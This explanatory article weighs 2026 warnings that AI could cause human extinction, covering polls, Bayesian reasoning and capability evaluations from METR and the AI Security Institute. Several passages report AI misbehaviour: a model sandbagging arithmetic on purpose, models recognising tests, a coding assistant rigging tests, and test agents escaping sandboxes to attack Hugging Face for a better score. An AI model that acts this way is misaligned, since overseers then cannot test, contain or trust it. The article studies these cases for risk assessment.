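# How to weigh warnings that AI could cause human extinction

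## What a claim that AI could end humanity says

For decades some computer scientists have warned that machines more capable than people could escape human control, and a number of them think such machines could cause human extinction. Other researchers reply that AI systems are too limited for that, that the argument is too speculative, or that the warning sounds too much like earlier predictions of doom. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

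The researcher was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician by training who had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 8 September he posted a thread on X, much of which appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that those who work on the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

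Resignations over safety were not unusual by then, but Evan Hubinger's reply to this one was. He leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and did not resign. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The figure is his own and not a company estimate, as Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out.

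The thread drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence. Some reactions were hostile. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies of Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation.

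Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Liberals have also become more likely than conservatives to worry about extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

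Little in the warning was new. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, still the best-known earlier warning. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories gave no probability or date, both of which Hubinger supplied, and no account of how extinction would come about.

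### What the laboratories believe, and what AI will do

Read literally, Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what researchers believe. Most readers took it as a claim about AI itself, which needs different evidence.

The evidence that AI researchers hold this belief is fairly good. Coxon had heard colleagues express the fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors), confirming this in public and adding that concern tends to rise with seniority. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar replies. Anna Wang, who moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, called the view "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers hold it. Even Marcus, a firm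 critic of the extinction forecast, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon is in a position to report what people at the two companies commonly think.

The replies to the thread can't substitute for a survey of the staff, because people who agreed with it had more reason to reply than people who thought it silly. Coxon himself wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is in tension with a general statement about what the builders of AI believe. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who also joined in, said that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction. It seems safe to say that many researchers at these companies sincerely think AI could kill everyone, but nobody has shown how many.

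Even if every one of them thought so, they could still be wrong. Sincere belief is evidence of a danger only to the extent that people in their position are more likely to believe in it when it exists than when it doesn't, and no number of confirmations on X can establish that. Hubinger also gave reasons for his belief. He wrote that Anthropic has no solution to alignment, and that the process by which AI improves AI is moving faster than the company had expected. Readers can examine those reasons directly, and their strength doesn't depend on who holds them.

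### The terms

*Extinction* means the death of every human being. *Existential catastrophe* is wider and covers both extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control to AI. Speakers often blur the distinction. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, as writing that he expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Christiano was describing an existential catastrophe, but not necessarily extinction, since some people might survive.

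A *superintelligence* is an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Coxon and Hubinger both expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build even more capable ones.

*Misalignment* means that a system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It is a matter of degree and often harmless. A coding assistant that rigs a test to make its program appear to work is misaligned, but this does not cause deaths. The fear is of a misaligned system so capable that people cannot correct it afterwards. A person could also cause a disaster without any misalignment, by using an obedient system to make a biological weapon.

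*P(doom)* is a person's own probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. People who give one often don't say what catastrophe they mean or by what date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines doom as an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* defines it as a catastrophe severe enough to threaten human survival, which could include a disaster with survivors.

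The famous numbers measure different things, so it would be a mistake to compare them as if they were competing measurements. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is the chance of extinction within ten years. Hinton's 10% to 20%, as Axios reports it, is also about extinction but has no time limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might mean almost anything. He has since objected, in International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, that a single figure makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when the chance is very low if the industry and governments choose well and higher if they choose badly. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

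### Three readings of "AI could kill us all"

Even once its terms are defined, the sentence "AI could kill us all" is ambiguous. It might mean that a system in use today could do it, that a later system could, or that a later system probably will by a stated date.

No prominent figure in the September episode claimed that today's systems could end humanity. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He thinks the worst current models can do is hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Hubinger added in a follow-up to his own post that he thinks the risk from present models is low. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of scientists, similarly concludes that today's systems cannot cause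 humanity to lose control, according to Axios.

Coxon asserted that a later AI system, perhaps one only a few years away, could end humanity. His nearest dates refer to loss of control rather than extinction. He told the Wall Street Journal, for example, that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

Hubinger's estimate is harder to classify. It includes a number and a deadline, which makes it a stronger claim than that extinction is possible, but it is far weaker than "probably". Someone who puts the risk at 11% thinks there is an 89% chance that AI will not kill everyone in the next ten years. The 17% of Americans who told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity made a much stronger claim. Still, 10% is very high for a risk of this kind. Axios compares it to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation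 of planes ends in catastrophe. People inside an AI lab can also use the same figure as shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent.

These distinctions matter most when somebody cites a test. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when it is prompted and equipped to do its best. If evaluators give a current model every tool that might help, and it still cannot copy itself to another machine, hide what it is doing or resist a shutdown, that is good evidence that this model could not wipe out humanity. Coxon could accept that result without changing his warning, because the warning concerns a system that nobody has built.

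If a present model showed all the abilities needed to end humanity, the claim about later systems would follow almost directly, since a better system could presumably do the same things, but a failed test doesn't show that later models will fail too. Failed tests can still provide indirect evidence about later models if each new model gets further than the last, assuming that the trend continues. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. These incidents are far from extinction, but they are indirect evidence of this kind because they show that present systems have some of the abilities needed.

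### How far a warning should move a listener

A listener can assess the claim by looking at measured capability, the reasoning behind the warning, and the record of similar warnings. Measured capability is the most concrete, and for the reason just given it bears most directly on present systems. The reasoning is the series of steps that leads from building a superintelligence to the death of everyone. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with systems that do not exist yet, and a listener can check each step without trusting the person who made the argument. To use the record, a listener sets aside the details of the argument and asks how often people who gave this kind of warning turned out to be right, which requires deciding which warnings count as the same kind.

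All three yield evidence, and there is a standard way to express how strong a piece of evidence is. Take the probability of seeing it if the claim is true and divide by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence is worthless, however dramatic it may be. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such changes of mind, then takes a simple form:

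posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way to write a probability. For example, a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after considering it.

In an example with invented numbers, a listener starts with a 1% probability that a danger is real. She thinks insiders will issue a warning 90% of the time if it is real and 30% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so hearing a warning moves her odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. If she thought insiders would issue a warning only 5% of the time when the danger was not real, the ratio would be 18. Her odds would then rise to 18:99, a probability of about 15%.

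The same calculation can be done by counting cases. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 involve a real danger, and 90 of those produce a warning. If 30% of the 9,900 harmless cases also produce a warning, there are 2,970 false alarms and 90 true ones. If only 5% of the harmless cases do, there are 495 false alarms.

In both versions, insiders would almost certainly give the warning if the danger were real. The difference between the versions, a factor of about five, comes entirely from how likely insiders are to raise a false alarm. Much of the dispute over Coxon and Hubinger bears on that likelihood. If, as critics charge, the companies also profit from frightening people, false alarms are more likely and the warning is weaker evidence of danger.

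Talking Points Memo complained after the Coxon thread that AI researchers put probabilities on things they have no framework to assign them to. This is a fair complaint about precision, and it applies to the 1% above as much as to anyone's p(doom), but the rule can still check whether a listener's beliefs are consistent. A listener who starts at 1% needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach an even chance. If insiders would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real, they would have to warn less than 1% of the time when it isn't. Anyone who started near 1% and finished the thread thinking extinction as likely as not has assumed something like this, probably without noticing.

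The rule also settles how much weight to give the size of an audience. Coxon's warning drew 100 million views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the gap mostly to timing, since by September a majority of Americans had turned against data centres and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He also cites the *availability cascade* described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the likelihood ratio of 100 million views is close to 1. Coxon's larger audience therefore gives a listener who found Sharma unpersuasive in February no reason to find Coxon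 persuasive.

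## What tests of AI systems can show about extinction

Direct evidence about what AI systems can do comes mostly from capability evaluations. Developers run them, and so do outside bodies such as the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute. Evaluators pick a task that a dangerous system would have to be good at, such as breaking into a company's network. They give the model the tools it needs and try different prompts and set-ups until it seems to be performing as well as it can, which is called *elicitation*. Then they score its attempts and compare the score with a threshold.

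Tests of whether a model could do serious damage differ from ordinary product tests mainly in elicitation, which means drawing out what the model is capable of. A company can find out whether customers will like a model by testing it the way they would use it, but an evaluator has to estimate what the model could do for someone who spent months getting the most out of it.

### The argument from inability

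When a model does badly, the evaluators can argue as follows:

1. Causing the harm requires ability C.
2. This model lacks C.
3. So this model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do. Even a thoroughly misaligned system is safe in that respect, at least for now, if it can't do the damage. Lacking a single necessary ability is enough to rule a model out. If ending humanity would take skill at hacking, months of undetected planning and some way to keep the computers running without people, then a model that can't plan for months couldn't do it, however good it is at hacking.

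A success does not support a comparable conclusion, because a model that has C may lack something else it would need to cause extinction, or may never use C to do harm.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 bases its conclusion about loss of control on roughly this argument, and is probably the most authoritative statement of it. According to the report, for people to lose control of a system, the system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from intervening. The report found only early signs of these abilities in the systems that existed when it came out in February 2026.

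The premise that the harm requires ability C can be wrong, because evaluators decide which abilities are required by imagining how the harm might happen, and they might miss a route. For example, a model that can't do laboratory work might persuade or pay someone to do it. The premise that the model lacks C can also be wrong, because evaluators can't observe a lack of ability directly and have to infer it from failed attempts.

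### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI ability are METR's *time horizons*. They track general technical skill rather than any particular danger, but almost every scenario in which AI ends humanity involves a system that can do long technical projects by itself. The METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

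To measure it, METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates. It then adjusts the model's set-up on a small group of practice tasks and gives it six runs at each task in a larger group. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating, because a model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve can be written as

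p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so with β equal to 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the original ChatGPT model had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. These times measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they get right much faster than people do.

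METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones METR had. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR (2026) had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its suite when it expanded the suite in January.

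In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR wrote that it needed to build much longer tasks. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. So by the spring, the most widely cited measure of AI ability could no longer reliably measure the best models.

On 20 November, METR published a new version by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, with longer and more open-ended tasks and a title that ends "and are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing figures from The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

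Models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR had them design evaluations, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving on these tasks too. METR rates the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

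Other test suites are also too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure how well the model does without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers had predicted that such time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. They estimated GPT-6 Astra's at between 8 minutes and an hour, and couldn't be more exact because the model solved nearly all their test problems.

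If a model passes every task in a test, the result shows only that its abilities extend at least as far as the hardest task, and perhaps much further. The result can't support the reassuring argument that the model is too limited to be dangerous, because that argument requires evidence of the model failing at something. It can't establish a new danger either.

### A simulated attack on a network

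A time horizon summarises performance on many small tasks, but a real attack on a company is one long operation in which each step depends on the last. To test AI systems on this kind of operation, the AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

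Opus 4.6, the 12-hour model from February, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished the attack. At the time, someone could reasonably have made the argument from inability, because taking over a network requires completing all the steps and no model had ever done so.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released it only to selected organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", whose target includes control systems for physical equipment. The institute cautioned against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and had little chance to show what it could do with the controls.

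The warning was justified. By May the institute had tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a competitor's model, finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. About three months passed between the release of a model that could complete neither attack and the report of one that could complete both, and the last part of that improvement came from a later version of an existing product rather than a new one.

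With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The earlier score of zero is uncertain too, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Ten straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as 26%. Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, because at a rate of 5%, fifty independent attempts would produce at least one success about 92% of the time.

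The simulation was also easier than most real targets. Nobody was defending the network, there was little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems without human help, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Even the later results therefore leave room for some reassurance about well-defended networks, but less than a failed attack would give, because nobody had tested the model against one.

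### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a network during a test without cheating, we know it can break into that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but there are other possible explanations.

Evaluators often give an AI model too few tokens to show what it can do. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, and having more of them gives a model more room to think and try again. To make models comparable over time, the AI Security Institute limits them to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. On the network simulation, where the limit was 100 million tokens, models were still improving when they ran out.

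How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how well the evaluators tried to elicit it. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If the elicitation is good enough that a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%. If the elicitation is poor and a capable model would fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 37.5%. A report that a model failed is therefore hard to use unless it also describes how hard the evaluators tried.

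Another explanation is that the model recognised the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human comparison group. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that it has since become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and that this makes testing before release less reliable.

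A test can mislead if the model recognises it and then doesn't do its best, and there is some evidence that models sometimes hold back. In an experiment in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came across a document implying that its developers would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored highly, and it then did worse at multiplication on purpose. This shows that a low score can be deliberate, but it gives little evidence of how often models do this unprompted, because the researchers had set up the situation to see whether it would happen.

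The problem of models spotting tests affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model can pretend to be well behaved or incompetent, but it can't succeed at a task, such as taking over a network, without having the ability to do it. As models get better at spotting tests, their failures should become somewhat weaker evidence of inability, while their successes should remain almost as strong as evidence of ability. This weakens the argument from inability, which relies only on failures.

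### Whether scores carry over to the world

Test results can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizons are therefore almost no evidence about the large risks people use them to illustrate. He quotes METR's own acknowledgment that the tasks involve no other agents, hardly any of them limit resources, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Anyone trying to overpower humanity would face limited resources, lasting consequences from mistakes, and other agents, including people fighting back.

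OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the tasks its researchers give them that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, according to company figures reported in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR's tests suggest that the best models succeed half the time at tasks that take a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, more than 30 times shorter than the benchmarks would suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, November 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own work and that none met its standard for employees.

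The lower figures may understate what the models can do, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve. OpenAI says this may have happened. The lower figures have also risen since March, when OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. The gap between tests and real work is therefore a good reason to think that current models are less capable than their scores suggest, but a much weaker reason to think the same of later models.

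The gap may be widest in the physical world. Many people worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and models do well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether models help novices in a laboratory. The trial had 153 participants. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet, and both attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

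Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent both with AI slightly hindering novices and with AI more than doubling their chance of success.

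This trial is the best evidence available on the question because it measured what people did in the lab instead of what a model could write about it. It counts against the idea that anyone with a chatbot could make a pathogen in 2025. It provides no evidence about trained biologists, who would need different help, or about models released since the summer of 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a 2026 model.

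### The developers' own ratings

AI companies compare evaluation results with thresholds they set themselves and publish the outcome, usually in a *system card*, the document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers chemical and biological weapons. It says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

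A threshold marks the point at which a company has promised to do something, such as restrict access or improve security. It is not a rating of extinction risk. A "Critical" rating in cybersecurity means that OpenAI thinks the model could do grave damage to computer systems, but many other things would have to happen for that damage to kill everyone.

The rating closest to the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger is the one for AI research, since both warn of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said that it did not believe its models had reached it, and invited METR to check, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

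METR published its report on 5 November after 11 weeks of work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall best guess was that the pace had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more only six weeks earlier.

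METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 given in the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, partly because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People outside the company could not have calculated the new figure. They still can't fully check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warns that the index behind the figure consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Cotra may well be right, but the uncertainty is wide enough that Anthropic could have been right in August too.

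Ratings also go out of date. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was already available, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports. The "not crossed" rating for Mythos 5 in June does not cover either model. Evaluators have to run the tests again for new models, and if the old tests have become too easy, they have to write new ones first.

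### When agents under test reached real systems

Evaluators normally run dangerous tests in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from other computers. In 2026 this isolation failed several times. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

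These incidents are strong evidence of ability, as successes usually are. The targets were real, and no one had simplified them for a test. The Hugging Face attack also involved several hundred agents working together, whereas most evaluations measure what one agent can do in one run. Even if a test finds that one agent lacks an ability, several hundred working together may still have it.

The incidents are also evidence about behaviour, which capability evaluations aren't designed to measure. An evaluator who tells a model to attack a network learns whether it can. At Hugging Face, the agents attacked a target that nobody had given them. METR says they seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test would score them. There is no sign that they were trying to hurt anyone, and it would be wrong to describe this as a rehearsal for a takeover. Still, a system that breaks into another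 company's computers to do better on a test is misaligned in the sense defined earlier, and the people in charge did not stop it in time.

The containment failures were partly ordinary human error. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, which better configuration can fix. The incidents are therefore less alarming as evidence about AI, but they give more reason to worry about the companies, which will presumably make mistakes with more capable systems too. They should raise the estimated risk of extinction much more for someone who had counted on sandboxes to hold than for someone who already assumed that agents would sometimes get out.

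None of this evidence yields a probability of extinction. When the AI Security Institute reports 6 successes in 10 attempts, it is estimating how often a particular model would succeed at a particular task under the same conditions. Estimating the chance that AI kills everyone would also require knowing what later models will be able to do, whether they or their users will attempt something catastrophic, whether people will notice and stop them, and whether anyone would survive. Trends in test results give some evidence about what later models will be able to do, and incidents give a little evidence about whether catastrophic attempts will occur and be stopped. No experiment can show whether anyone would survive. Neither Hubinger's 10% nor a skeptic's estimate of practically zero can therefore have come from an evaluation alone.

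## The case that AI systems are too limited to be dangerous

Anyone who puts the risk of extinction near zero must make assumptions about systems that nobody has built or can test. Capability skeptics expect those systems to fall short, for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expect the methods behind today's models to hit a limit. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people who fear superintelligence misunderstand what intelligence is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to gain power over the world slowly, however capable it becomes.

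A person can hold one of these views without the others, or can reject the idea that AI is weak and still think the risk is low. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. Yet in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he puts extinction by AI in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow.

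### Whether current methods will hit a limit

A language model writes by predicting the next token over and over. LeCun has argued that this makes long answers unreliable, because mistakes pile up. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer wrong, and nothing puts it right again, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

(1 − e)^n

If e is 1% per token, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. The formula is right if a model can't recover from a mistake, but newer models check their work. If a model caught 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate would fall to 0.01%, and a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 90% of the time. The growth of METR's time horizons suggests that models have become much better at recovering, because there are many chances to go wrong in a long task.

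LeCun also has an argument that doesn't depend on the formula. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in more data through her eyes than the largest language models have from text. She knows how objects behave although nobody described it to her. LeCun concludes that text can't teach a machine how the world works, and that a machine needs an internal model of the world that it can use to predict the results of its actions. He left Meta to found a company that is trying to build such systems. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

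Marcus is more concerned with reliability. He thinks neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that making the networks bigger will not fix this. He believes a trustworthy system also needs symbolic components, which apply explicit rules as ordinary software does. He published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4.

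Even if both men are right about language models, that offers little reassurance about AI, because they want developers to add what is missing. Developers have already added a good deal since GPT-3. They now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them run programs and search the web. Marcus sees some of this as the hybrid approach he recommended. That is a fair defence of his theory, but if he is right, a limit on pure language models is little reason to expect a limit on the systems companies sell.

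### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Pinker's objection would apply to any method, because it concerns the idea of superintelligence itself. He has argued about it for years with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that in one version ends with AI killing everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in a 2022 email exchange with both of them. He recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

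On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thinks debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport that rewards zingers, so he offered his arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

Alexander quotes Pinker's main argument before answering it. Pinker says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, smart humans, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

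In medicine, the need for experiments would limit even a very clever AI system. It might propose a better drug than any chemist could, but several drugs may look equally good in theory, and someone has to give them to patients to find out which one works. If the disease takes five years to develop, a trial of prevention will take years too, however fast the system thinks.

Alexander replies that his argument only requires comparing levels of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no good argument for putting the limit at any particular level, such as the present one or just below the human one.

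Alexander also argues that intelligence is more like a quantity than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, or *g*. Pinker accepts *g* in humans and has written about it. Alexander cites studies that found similar factors in rats and across primate species. Pinker had already discussed extending the idea beyond humans in an email exchange that Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. In that exchange, Hanania suggested that years of hearing bad objections to *g* had primed people to imagine a single scale that also includes other species and machines.

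For machines, Alexander's main evidence is a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who compared many language models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to programming and found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation. If eight benchmarks were unrelated, the largest factor would account for only about an eighth. Epoch AI uses a similar idea in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model.

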